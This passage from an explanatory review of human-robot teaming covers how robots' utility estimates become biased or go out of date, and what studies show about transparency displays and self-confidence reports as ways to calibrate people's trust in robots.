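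2. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. Replacing the former with the latter can only lower the result again.
3. What remains is the error in the estimate for the truly best option, which is zero on average.

The winner's own error must therefore be zero or higher on average.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler calculate it as 0.56 standard deviations for two equal options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, figures that Ben-Haim reproduces. If ten options are each worth 10 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate will be about 13.1 on average. If the options are ten equally good robots competing for one job, the job goes to the robot whose estimate has the largest positive error. Q-learning has the same problem because its update rule takes the highest of several learned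 estimates at every step.

When the options really differ, the effect shrinks. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equal gaps between their true values:

| Gap, in standard deviations of the error | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These are the corrected values. The original paper put the overestimate at only 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation, because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the error in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a consultant pointed it out. Ben-Haim's notes still show the old numbers.

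The correction matters even when a robot usually chooses well. If the options are worth 8, 10 and 12 and the errors again have a standard deviation of 2, the robot picks the best option 73% of the time, but its estimate for the chosen option is still about 1.1 points too high on average. People judge a robot partly by whether its results match what they expected, so these overestimates could damage their trust even when the choice was right.

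Errors that all the options share don't have this effect. If the robot overestimates its battery and this raises every utility by the same amount, the estimates are too high, but their ranking doesn't change and picking the highest adds no further bias. One robot's estimates for its own options probably share much of their error. Estimates from several robots with separate sensors share less, so the curse should be worse in auctions between robots.

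### Correcting the winning number

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically and mix it with what the robot believed beforehand. For normal errors, the adjusted utility is

adjusted utility = earlier belief + w × (estimate − earlier belief)

where w is the variance of the earlier belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. The noisier the estimate, the smaller w becomes and the less the robot listens to it.

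Suppose that suspicious objects on past patrols were worth 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The robot's estimate of 12 for the bag comes from a blurred image, and its error has a standard deviation of 4, so w is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 and the adjusted utility is 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 8. The robot sees the earth clearly, so the error in its estimate of 9 has a standard deviation of only 1, which makes w 0.8 and the adjusted utility 8.6. The robot should now go to the earth, as the soldier wanted. If both estimates had been equally noisy, the adjustment would have lowered them without changing their order.

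Adjusting in this way removes the curse if the earlier belief and the error sizes are right. Ben-Haim objects that it's unclear where those probabilities should come from. One answer is to estimate them from the options themselves, treating the options as members of a common group with some average and spread. This approach is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did a paper the blogger co-wrote a year later. Two objects on one street are too few to estimate a group average, but a log of several hundred patrols might be enough.

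Ben-Haim prefers a method that needs no probabilities. The robot's user sets a minimum acceptable value, and the robot picks the option whose estimate could be furthest off and still meet it. In the simplest version, the robot subtracts the minimum from each estimate and divides by the size of the error. With a minimum of 6, the bag scores (12 − 6) / 4 = 1.5 and the earth scores (9 − 6) / 1 = 3, so the robot goes to the earth. With a minimum of 10, the earth's estimate of 9 is too low, so the robot goes to the bag. The soldier may find it easier to say what she would settle for than to give probabilities, but she would need to do so before the robot moved off.

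### Estimates that go out of date

Adjusting for noise does not help with the truck, because the 12 was correct when the robot calculated it. The robot has to estimate again. According to *Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, the overhead depends on how demanding the assignment method is, how often the robots run it, and how many tasks they reconsider each time.

For small teams, gathering fresh utilities takes longer than calculating the assignment. Gerkey and Matarić's computer assigned tens of robots to tens of tasks in less than a millisecond. A central computer that reassigns 20 robots to 20 tasks needs 400 utilities each time, or 4,000 a second if it does this ten times a second. The robots can send several utilities in one message, but wireless networks add delays, and some utilities may be out of date by the time they arrive.

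Never reassigning robots can also reduce the team's total utility. When tasks arrive one at a time and robots can't switch, giving each new task to the best available robot can leave the team with as little as a third of the utility it could have achieved if it had known all the tasks in advance. Gerkey and Matarić note that no other method can guarantee more under those conditions.

A team therefore has to decide when a new assignment is worth the disruption. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Task Allocation in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams*, trained a program to make that decision. They simulated teams of people and robots looking for pollution. The larger team had 12 people and 16 robots, with 130 sites. The simulator added noise to its readings of people's fatigue, broke robots at random, changed what a site required, and sometimes gave a robot's position or speed from the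 previous step instead of the current one. At each step the program decided whether to reassign anyone, and frequent reassignment reduced its reward during training.

In 500 new scenarios for each team size, the program scored higher than a version that reassigned tasks at every step. The score counted only how well the team identified hazards, so reassigning less often improved the hazard identification itself. The score fell when the program lost the part that reconstructed outdated values from recent history and estimated fatigue partly from hours worked. Yuan and colleagues also simulated the people, using a formula for how fatigue and workload affect accuracy. Constant reassignment might hurt real people's performance more than the formula allows for, because they have to work out what their new task is.

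Research on robot-only teams offers less demanding ways to keep utility estimates up to date. In *Adaptive Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* (2020), each robot's suitability for a task rises or falls with its actual progress, so a robot stuck in sand loses the task even if no one has modeled the effects of sand. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Task-Assignment with Uncertain Execution Times and Preferences* (2025) deals with recurring tasks whose duration, resource use and reward vary each time. For simplicity, it assumes that they vary around a fixed pattern, so it addresses uncertainty more than change. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2025) keeps robots with special equipment near tasks that might need it. In simulated disaster relief, this raised the mission's expected value by up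 to 15% compared with sending spare robots to every doubtful task, and by up to 18% compared with waiting until the need was certain.

### Estimating what a person will do

In a team with people, some of the uncertain quantities describe the person. Yu and colleagues' robot had to estimate whether its partner would agree to help. MICoBot compares the time the robot would need for a step, with failures counted as lost time, against

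human cost = effort factor × human time / probability of agreeing

The effort factor was 10 in the trials with people, so a second of a person's time counted as much as ten of the robot's. Suppose a step would take the person 2 seconds and the robot 30. If the robot estimates a 0.8 chance that the person will agree to help, asking counts as 25 seconds of robot time, so it asks. At 0.6, asking counts as 33 seconds, so the robot does the step itself. The choice changes at 0.67, so this step has a margin in much the same sense as Liu and Shell's.

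MICoBot uses a language model to estimate the probability from the conversation so far. In one trial the estimate fell to 0.05 after two refusals and rose to 0.8 after the person agreed twice. Even a "thank you" raised it. Over 33 estimates the average error was 0.11, which is enough to change the decision in the example if the true chance is 0.7. But Yu and colleagues measured that error against the share of requests the person had accepted up to then, so it doesn't show how well the estimate predicts the next answer, only how well it fits past ones.

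A robot that overestimates someone's willingness to help will ask too much of them, and one that underestimates it will attempt steps it is bad at. Yu and colleagues call a correct estimate "critical", but their simulation gives little support for this. MICoBot completed 51 of 80 simulated tasks with the estimate and 50 without it. A likely explanation is that the estimate wouldn't have changed the decision on many steps. If the robot can't use scissors, it has to ask for help whether the chance that the person agrees is 0.3 or 0.9. The estimate may still spare people from unwelcome requests, which a count of completed tasks wouldn't show.

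In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), the robot responds to what the person is doing instead of predicting her choice. She does whatever part of the task she likes while a camera tracks what she is handling. The robot keeps recalculating a cost for each remaining activity and takes the one with the lowest cost above zero. The cost is the product of several factors. One is 0.01 if she has asked the robot to do the activity, 100 if she wants to do it herself, and 1 if she hasn't said. Another is higher for objects closer to her hand, up to a maximum of 1. A factor of zero rules out an activity, for instance one that would get in her way. If she picks up a screwdriver that belongs in a drawer, the robot stays away from the drawer.

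Suppose a wrench lies half a metre from her hand and a roll of tape 2 metres away. Their distance factors are 1 and 0.25, so the robot takes the tape. If she asks it to handle the wrench, the wrench's cost drops to 0.01 and the robot takes the wrench instead. Merlo and colleagues chose multiplication over a weighted sum partly because it makes each factor's effect on the decision easier to see. It also spares them from choosing weights.

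They tested the system in a pilot study and with 14 participants, and report that it has potential for intuitive collaboration without adding to people's perceived workload. Fresh estimates can still be wrong. A language model turns the person's spoken request into the factor of 0.01, 1 or 100, and the program checks only that the answer is one of those three values. If the model mixes up who should do what, the cost is off by a factor of 10,000, and the check won't catch it.

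## Showing people what the robot pursues and why

A teammate can only correct a robot's estimate if she knows what the estimate depends on. The soldier may have noticed the mud on robot B's camera, but that only helps if she also knows the robot used the camera to judge the bag. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) gives a similar example, in which a rescue robot chooses where to search by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. Someone who knows this, and also knows that the ground sensors are compromised, can take over more of the navigation.

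Lyons proposes that a robot should show people four things: its purpose and broad priorities, its progress on the current task, how it reaches decisions, and its understanding of its surroundings. Lyons did not test this conceptual model in an experiment, and noted at the time that few studies had examined how transparency affects the performance of people and robots. Several research groups have since tested displays and explanations of this kind.

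### Tools and companions

Wortham and Theodorou begin with the rule that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent", from the Principles of Robotics, a 2011 document from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. They doubt that the obvious argument for this rule holds for every robot. The argument is that people trust a robot more when they can see how it makes decisions, and that a robot they trust is more useful to them. Wortham and Theodorou point out that people need trust mainly when they can't see what a robot is doing, so transparency might replace trust instead of increasing it.

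They mainly argue that the effect of transparency depends on what the robot is for. In a factory, the designer and the user both want the robot to finish a technical task, and seeing its reasoning helps them. In a care home, a robot might keep a patient company while covertly monitoring her health. It's a tool for the nurse but a companion for the patient, who benefits from it partly because she sees it as having a mind of its own. If she could see how it makes decisions, it might seem less intelligent and she might benefit less from its company.

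Wortham and Theodorou also suggest a deeper reason. We value companions partly because they have interests of their own and still choose to spend time with us. A robot that makes it obvious that companionship is its only purpose can't offer that. But they point out that a television in the corner of the room provides some companionship, although everyone knows it has no mind. They present the whole argument as a hypothesis.

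Part of the argument depends on how we measure usefulness. If we measure a companion robot's usefulness by how much people trust it, anything that lowers trust makes it less useful by definition. The care-home example also combines two possible losses. The patient might enjoy the robot less because she no longer sees it as a companion, or she might trust it less because she has learned that it reports on her. In the second case, her lower trust would be better calibrated, even if the nurse found the robot less useful.

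The studies they cite favour transparency for robots that work in teams. In a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, nurses at an American hospital kept wondering whether a robot was meant to do what it did or whether they had made a mistake. Some took its correct behaviour for errors. Breazeal and colleagues found in 2005 that transparency reduced conflict when something went wrong in a joint task, and so made recovery easier. The soldier's robot is a tool in this sense, so showing her its reasoning should make it more useful.

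### What observers learn from a display of priorities

The same group then tested whether a display of a robot's decisions helps untrained people understand it. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) used a small tracked robot called R5, which moves around looking for people. R5 doesn't calculate utilities. Its program ranks six "drives" by priority, including protecting its motors, checking whether a heat source is a human, backing away from obstacles and roaming. Each drive has a condition that triggers it, and a higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower-priority one. The display showed the drives as labelled boxes and highlighted the active ones, without further explanation.

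In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half with the display alongside. In the second, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person for at least three minutes, with the display on for some and off for others. Participants in both experiments then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know which group each person was in scored the answers for accuracy.

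| | Video, no display | Video, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of understanding (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display nearly doubled the accuracy scores in both experiments, and differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Even so, people who saw the display averaged little more than half marks. Some participants with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was making a 3D map, looking for certain colours or preparing to throw something into a bucket. Yet 89% of those who saw the robot in person with the display said they understood its objective, so the display may have raised their confidence more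 than their understanding.

In the video experiment, more people thought the robot was thinking when they could see its drives, though the difference was only just significant. In person the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance. These results don't support the idea that transparency makes a robot seem less like an agent. *How to design trustworthy robot butlers*, in The Conversation, calls the video result an encouraging sign that a robot can be openly a machine and still engage people. At the science centre, 12 people who saw the display reported feeling happy, compared with 5 who didn't see it, but the overall difference in reported emotions fell just short of significance.

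A few minutes at a science centre are very different from months in a care home, so the hypothesis about companions is still largely untested. The experiments also didn't measure trust or give participants a task to do with the robot. They show that a display can improve understanding, which is an early step between the robot's utility estimate and the team's result.

A robot can also speak its choices of behaviour aloud. Wortham and Rogers (2017) found in *The Muttering Robot* that this improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display did. Speech might be the better option for a soldier who has to keep her eyes on the street. A phone can also overlay the information on the scene. In a study described in NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, an overlay of a robot's goals, planned routes and safety zones made people significantly better at anticipating what it would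 do and at spotting hazards.

### Three levels of transparency

Many studies of robot displays use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The model specifies what a robot should show to support each of these:

1. Level 1 is the robot's current state, goals, actions and plans.
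2. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
3. Level 3 is the outcome it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

On the street, a level 1 display would show the soldier that the robot is heading for the bag. Level 2 would add that the robot prefers the bag because the drive is short. Level 3 would add that the robot expects to finish in two minutes with an 80% chance of success. A display can include any combination of the three levels.

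*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three programmes of experiments on the model, all in simulated military settings. In one, Selkowitz and colleagues had participants watch a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robotic mule that carried the squad's supplies. Each participant used four displays in varying order. The simplest showed level 1. The second added the main motive behind the robot's current action, such as saving time. The third added predictions, such as when the robot would arrive and what resources it would use. The fourth added the uncertainty in the robot's information.

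People trusted the robot most with the third display, significantly more than with the first or second. The type of display explained about 10% of the variation in their trust ratings. With the third display, they also predicted the robot's future state better than with the first two, and understood its reasoning better than with the second. Their workload didn't differ between the displays. Adding uncertainty made no significant difference to trust and didn't further improve their awareness of the robot.

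The review doesn't report any gain from adding the motive alone. The significant improvements came when people also saw the predictions. That may be because the level 1 display already included the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, so the second display added little. People may also understand a motive better when they see what it leads to. For example, "saving time" is vague until the display shows how much time the robot expects to save.

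Another programme tested whether displays help people decide when to follow a robot's advice. Mercado and colleagues gave students a software planner that suggested, sometimes wrongly, how to deploy a group of unmanned vehicles. The students chose which plans to carry out. They were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when the display showed all three levels of transparency. They also trusted the planner more, and their response times and workload did not increase.

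This is stronger evidence than a trust rating, because it measures whether people relied on the planner at the right times. But the top level combined predictions with uncertainty, so we can't tell which of them helped. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up study. People again performed best with the most complete display, which included the uncertainty. This time they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read, though their workload didn't increase. A few extra seconds may be fine when planning a patrol, but they could leave the soldier too little time to take over the controls.

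The placement of the information also matters when several people and robots work together. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 18 students work in pairs, each pair using tablets to direct nine real robots that moved objects around a room. The students tried four displays: one without information from the robots, one with labels on the robots, one with panels around the edge of the screen, and one with both.

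Overall trust differed significantly between the displays and was highest for the panels alone, although the students rated the combined display the most informative. Mental demand didn't differ significantly. The labels and the panels each covered all three SAT levels, so the levels can't explain the difference in trust. One possible reason is that the panels stayed visible wherever the students pointed their tablets, whereas the students had to aim the camera at a robot to see its label.

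### When a reason helps and when it doesn't

The third research programme in the review looked at reasons by themselves. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from RoboLeader, a program that recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, such as one hour. The researchers kept everyone busy with other tasks to encourage complacency, meaning accepting the program's advice without checking it.

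In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the proposed one. Those who saw the reason for the recommendation were less complacent and chose better routes than those who saw only the recommendation, and their workload didn't increase. Participants who also saw the time of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason. An hour-old fog report is hard to act on, since the fog may have lifted or thickened.

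The two groups that performed worse also rated their trust in RoboLeader higher. A designer who chose among these reports by trust ratings would therefore have picked a less helpful one. The most helpful reason may have lowered trust by giving people something specific to check.

In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons no longer gave a clear benefit. People who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse when they received reasons, while the others were less affected. The reasons may have helped in the first experiment mainly by telling people something they couldn't see for themselves. For participants who already knew the conditions on both routes, the reasons may have mostly added more to read, and perhaps gave the complacent ones an excuse to stop checking.

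*Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* compared explanations from a robot that folds and moves clothes. The researchers recruited 85 people and excluded some after a quality check. The remaining participants gave the highest transparency scores to short explanations in real time, and the second highest to detailed explanations when the robot changed its plan. These scores measure how transparent the robot seemed, not how well people worked with it.

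### Explaining reward weights

The robot's reward weights show how much time counts against its other goals, which a display that only gives "saving time" as the motive leaves out. The street robot's 12 for the bag was a quality of 16 minus 0.1 points for each of the 40 metres it had to drive. Suppose its 9 for the earth was a quality of 18 minus 9 points for driving 90 metres. The soldier might agree with both quality scores and still think that the robot shouldn't choose where to look for a bomb based on 50 extra metres of driving.

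The robot could show her the weight itself, 0.1 points per metre. This is precise and applies to every choice the robot makes, but she would have to do the arithmetic to find out what it means on this street.

She could also try to work out the weight from the robot's choices. If each metre reduced utility by 0.04 points, both objects would have a utility of 14.4. The robot's choice of the bag therefore shows that the weight is above 0.04, but not by how much. She could narrow it down with further examples. If the robot chooses the bag over an 18-point object 70 metres away, but chooses the 18-point object when it's 50 metres away, the weight must be between about 0.07 and 0.2. She would learn almost nothing from examples far from the point where the robot's choice switches.

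The third option is to show her that point directly. The earth has a utility of 12 at a distance of 60 metres, so the robot could report that it would have gone there first if the earth had been less than 60 metres away. She can compare this with her own judgement without doing any arithmetic. But the report only covers these two objects, and with five goals there would be many such points to report.

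We can test whether someone has understood the weights by asking her to predict a choice she hasn't seen. If the earth were 55 metres away, its utility would be 12.5 and the robot would go there. Someone who had only learned that the robot prefers nearby objects would expect it to choose the bag. Asking for a prediction is a better test than asking people whether they understand the robot, because many people who watched R5 overestimated their understanding.

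A good explanation of the weights may well lower the soldier's trust, because she might discover that the robot gives distance more weight than she does. The explanation would still have succeeded, since she would then know to check the robot's choices whenever a suspicious object was far away.

### Explanations and outcomes

People also judge a robot by its results, which may matter more to them than its reasons. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested both in a virtual military mission with 82 participants, most of them students. Each participant followed a four-legged robot to a point where a helicopter was due to drop supplies. In a training mission, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, as planned. In the real mission, it suddenly left the planned route.

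The robot gave half the participants spoken updates throughout and explained that the river had dried up, which made a faster route possible. It stayed silent for the others. Half of each group then learned that the shortcut had worked and they had arrived two minutes early, while the other half learned that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a 7-point scale before and after it changed course, and before and after the outcome.

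People's ratings of the robot fell when it changed course silently but stayed stable when it explained itself. The gap between the two groups was 1.2 points just after the change, 1.0 before the outcome and 0.8 at the end. The outcome made a larger difference at the end, with 1.6 points between success and failure. Workload and performance on a second task, counting barrels that might hide explosives, didn't differ between the groups.

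Kox and colleagues found that the outcome changed people's ratings by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself, although they had expected the explanation to soften the effect of a failure. They conclude that people give the outcome at least as much weight as the process. The final ratings of a silent robot that succeeded and an explaining robot that failed were not significantly different, so it would be too strong to conclude that the outcome matters twice as much.

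Some of the explanation's effect might come from the robot's voice rather than its reasons, since the comparison robot was silent. Kox and colleagues reply that the spoken updates made no difference during training, when everything went to plan, and that trust differed between the groups only once the robot did something unexpected. The voice alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, but a robot that announced its right turn without giving a reason would have been a better comparison.

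The more serious limitation is that the robot gave the same explanation before a success and before a failure. The river wasn't visible when the robot turned, so participants couldn't check whether it had really dried up. The explanation therefore kept trust equally high whether the robot had found a good shortcut or was leading them towards quicksand, so it didn't help them calibrate their trust. Participants also had to stay close to the robot, so the study couldn't show whether they would have chosen to rely on it.

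In some tasks, a robot can help people without giving reasons. In *Help or Hindrance*, Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025) tested a robotic crash cart, a trolley that stores supplies for medical emergencies. In 26 sessions, 84 people in teams of three or four practised resuscitating a dummy. A hidden operator had the cart tell them, by speech or flashing lights, which drawer to open and when to give medication. With either version, people reported a lower workload than with a silent cart and found the cart more useful and easier to use. Speech for the drawers and lights for the medication reminders worked best.

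A person looking for a syringe doesn't need to know why it's in drawer 1, and she can open the drawer to check. In a pilot study, even "Kindly open drawer 1" was too long, and people searched other drawers while they waited for the cart to finish. Tanjim and colleagues didn't measure trust or the quality of the treatment, and their analysis treated teammates as independent participants. Neither version of the cart gave reasons, so the results can't show whether reasons would have helped.

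### Whether reasons still matter once people see results

The argument against showing a robot's reasons is that its results are harder to misinterpret. A robot can give a convincing explanation for a bad decision, as in the quicksand case. A soldier who has watched her robot find explosives on fifty patrols has good evidence that it works, and a display of its reasons would take some of her attention away from the street. The second RoboLeader experiment suggests that reasons add little when people can already see the relevant facts.

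But results arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. Suppose the soldier thinks it equally likely that the robot's scans succeed 80% of the time or 50% of the time. After one success, she should put the chance that the rate is 80% at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. Even if every scan succeeded, she would need seven to be more than 95% sure. If she can see that the robot is working from a blurred image, she has a reason to doubt that scan before it starts.

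Results also describe how the robot performed in past conditions, whereas knowing its reasons can help a person spot a problem with the current decision. The 2018 review gives the example of a robot that plans around three constraints. A person with newer information may know that one no longer matters and tell the robot to ignore it. She could do this even if the robot had a perfect record, but only if she knew which constraints it was using.

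An earlier study cited by Kox and colleagues also supports the case for explanations. People making an omelette with a humanoid robot preferred an expressive robot that made mistakes to a more efficient one that didn't communicate. Kox and colleagues suggest that their own result differed because the stakes were higher. The quicksand ended the mission, while dropping an egg only delays an omelette. If they are right, explanations do the least to protect trust when failures are serious.

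But protecting trust after a failure is a poor test of an explanation. The first RoboLeader experiment and the study by Mercado and colleagues used a more useful test and found that people made better decisions with the information. The review does not describe a condition in either study in which people had also built up a long record of the robot's results. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people that record, show only half of them the reasons, and then let everyone overrule the robot when its reasoning contained a mistake they could spot.

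## Telling people how sure the robot is

The soldier can overrule the robot when she spots a mistake in its reasoning, but often she can't spot one. She doesn't see the blurred image behind the 12, and if she did, she might not know how much blur the software can handle. The robot could help by reporting how likely it is to do the job well, which researchers call self-assessment. People could then take the controls when the robot's confidence is low and leave it alone when its confidence is high, but only if that confidence is accurate.

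A utility doesn't show how sure the robot is of the outcome, even when the robot has calculated it perfectly. It's an average over possible outcomes, so a utility of 5 could mean a guaranteed 5 or a gamble between a large gain and the loss of the robot.

### Five things to be confident about

In 2015 Hutchins and colleagues proposed that autonomous systems should display their confidence in themselves, but people had to set the values by hand for each situation. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, began to replace this with calculations that the robot could do itself. The fullest account of the method comes from Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. It splits the robot's confidence into answers to five questions:

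1. Did the robot correctly understand what the person wants?
2. Does its model of the world match reality?
3. Did it find a good plan, given that model?
4. Is the plan likely to lead to acceptable outcomes?
5. How well did it do on similar tasks before?

Israelsen and colleagues' running example is a doughnut delivery truck that has to reach its destination before a motorcycle gang catches it. If every road leads past the gang, the truck should have little confidence in the outcome, however good its plan is. But the outcome can look just as bad on an easy map if the truck's computer hasn't finished planning. When they simulated an unfinished plan on a map with several escape routes, every run ended with a negative reward, and the truck's confidence in the outcome was the lowest possible. A dispatcher who saw only that figure might blame the roads and cancel the delivery, when the truck needed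 more time to plan.

To check a plan's quality, the robot compares its planning method with one its designers trust. On a small road network, methods that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted one. On a larger network, where the trusted method looked 25 moves ahead, only the methods that looked 22 or 28 moves ahead did about as well. Those that looked 7 or 10 moves ahead did much worse, but one that looked a single move ahead scored 0.83, where 1 means as good as the trusted method. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the methods looking 4 to 19 moves ahead could detect enough danger to make the truck hesitate, but not enough to get it past the gang.

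They had worked out detailed calculations only for the plan and the outcome. The question about understanding is especially hard. A robot might check its reward weights against a person's choices, but they know of no method for checking whether its model includes everything that matters to her. If the robot leaves out the time she spends in the open, it can't yet discover the omission by assessing itself.

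### From simulated rewards to a statement of confidence

To assess the outcome, the robot simulates its plan many times and records the total reward of each run. Someone sets a minimum acceptable reward. The robot then calculates two averages over all the runs. The gain, G, is how far a run finishes above the minimum, counting zero if it finishes below. The shortfall, L, is how far a run finishes below the minimum, counting zero if it finishes above. In its simplest version, the formula is

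confidence = (G − L) / (G + L)

The result lies between −1 and 1. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) divided this range into five labels: "very bad" (below −0.75), "bad" (up to −0.25), "fair" (up to 0.25), "good" (up to 0.75) and "very good" (above 0.75). Participants saw both of the bad labels, but the formula printed in the paper can't produce them, so the program presumably used something closer to the version above.

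Suppose the minimum is zero and the robot can scan either the bag or the earth:

| | If it succeeds | If it fails | Chance of failure | Expected reward | G | L | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 6 | −4 | 10% | 5 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.86 (very good) |
| Earth | 15 | −10 | 40% | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0.38 (good) |

A robot that compared only expected rewards would rate these scans equally. The soldier can see from the confidence figures that the earth is the riskier choice.

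The figures depend heavily on the minimum. G − L always equals the expected reward minus the minimum, so if she raised the minimum to 5, both scans would have a confidence of zero, or "fair". Conlon and colleagues told participants that "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, but the bag scan would still beat the minimum nine times out of ten. The formula balances the size of the gains against the size of the losses, but people could easily mistake the result for a probability.

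It can also give two different risks the same score. Suppose the robot could reach a third object by driving under a damaged wall, with a 90% chance of earning 10 and a 10% chance of losing 40 because the wall collapses. The expected reward is again 5, G is 9 and L is 4, so the confidence is 0.38, the same as for the earth. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity. One alternative they discuss counts only the chances of beating or missing the minimum. That would give the wall and the earth different scores, but it would give the wall the same score as the harmless bag scan. The soldier needs to know both how likely the robot is to fail and how bad a failure would be.

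### What operators did with the reports

Conlon and colleagues tested the labels online with 155 people. Participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, and could switch at any time between driving it themselves and letting it drive itself. The map showed only the robot's surroundings and the areas it had already explored. Obstacles blocked the robot, debris could knock it into a neighbouring square when it was driving itself, and craters ended the task in failure. Participants started each task with 5 points towards a bonus payment. They lost all 5 if the robot failed, 3 if they aborted the task, and 0.1 for each move they made themselves.

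The robot prepared its reports by simulating each layout 100 times. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for hitting a crater and 1 for every move. Using a minimum score of zero, it then displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Participants saw either these calculated reports or randomly chosen labels, and their robot either drove well or picked its move at random half the time. Everyone also did some tasks without reports.

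Robots failed significantly less often with calculated reports than without any. Conlon and colleagues describe the effect as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their chi-squared value of 19.8 over 904 tasks gives a V of about 0.15, which researchers would usually call small. Participants also aborted more tasks when they had reports. That is a sensible response to a warning when a task is hopeless, but it means some of the avoided failures may have become aborted tasks instead of successes.

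To see who was in control, the researchers calculated

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

Participants did significantly more of the driving when a calculated report was bad or very bad than when it was good or very good. They still let the robot do some driving after poor reports, perhaps partly because they lost points for driving themselves.

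The reports had little effect on how much people said they trusted the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability were slightly higher with calculated reports than without, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 and 0.25). The "small increases in self-reported trust" in the abstract could therefore be due to chance. The tests also appear to have treated repeated tasks and ratings by the same person as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The robot's driving had a large effect, with ratings about one standard deviation higher for the good driver.

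Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants may have rated only the robot's driving and ignored how well it assessed itself. Alternatively, the reports may have worked as intended. If favorable reports raised trust for some tasks and unfavorable reports lowered it for others, average trust might not have changed.

Participants tended to follow the labels in the reports whether or not they were accurate, so the reports aligned people's behaviour with the robot's real ability only when they were right. The abstract also claims, without this condition, that the reports align trust with the robot's proficiency. Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their test of failures, so we don't know how much harm a bad report did compared with no report.

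Even the calculated reports may have misled some participants. The paper describes simulations of the robot's intended driving but doesn't mention including the poor driver's random moves in them. If the simulations left these moves out, the poor driver reported its confidence as if it drove well. The published comparison of failures doesn't give separate results for the two robots.

Other studies give the reports some support. In one that Israelsen and colleagues summarise, 255 people decided whether to approve or cancel doughnut deliveries. They were penalised heavily for each approved delivery that the gang intercepted and lightly for each cancellation. Those who saw reports on both the outcome and the plan completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups, and said they trusted the truck slightly more. A later experiment with physical robots, where people could see the consequences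 of success and failure, had similar results.

### Updating the report when conditions change

A report made before the robot sets off can soon be out of date. If a truck blocks the street after the robot has reported very good confidence, the soldier would be better off without the report. The robot could rerun all its simulations every second, but that takes a lot of computing. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) presents a method that takes less computing, in which the robot reruns them only when something unexpected happens.

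The first simulations predict where the robot should be at each moment. Suppose they put it 5 metres along its path after 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the robot is at 4.75 metres, its "surprise index" is 0.62, because there was about a 62% chance that it would be at least that far from the predicted position. If it's at 4 metres, the index is only 0.05, and the robot has probably met something its model doesn't include. When the index falls below a threshold, the robot runs new simulations from its current position, adding any obstacles it has discovered, and reports its new confidence.

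In simulated trials, the index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model was accurate. It fell to 0.16 when a rough area the robot didn't know about slowed it down and disturbed its steering, and to 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked its path. In another set of trials, the robot could recognise both hazards when it reached them. Its calculated confidence started high, fell at the rough area, and dropped to almost zero at the wall.

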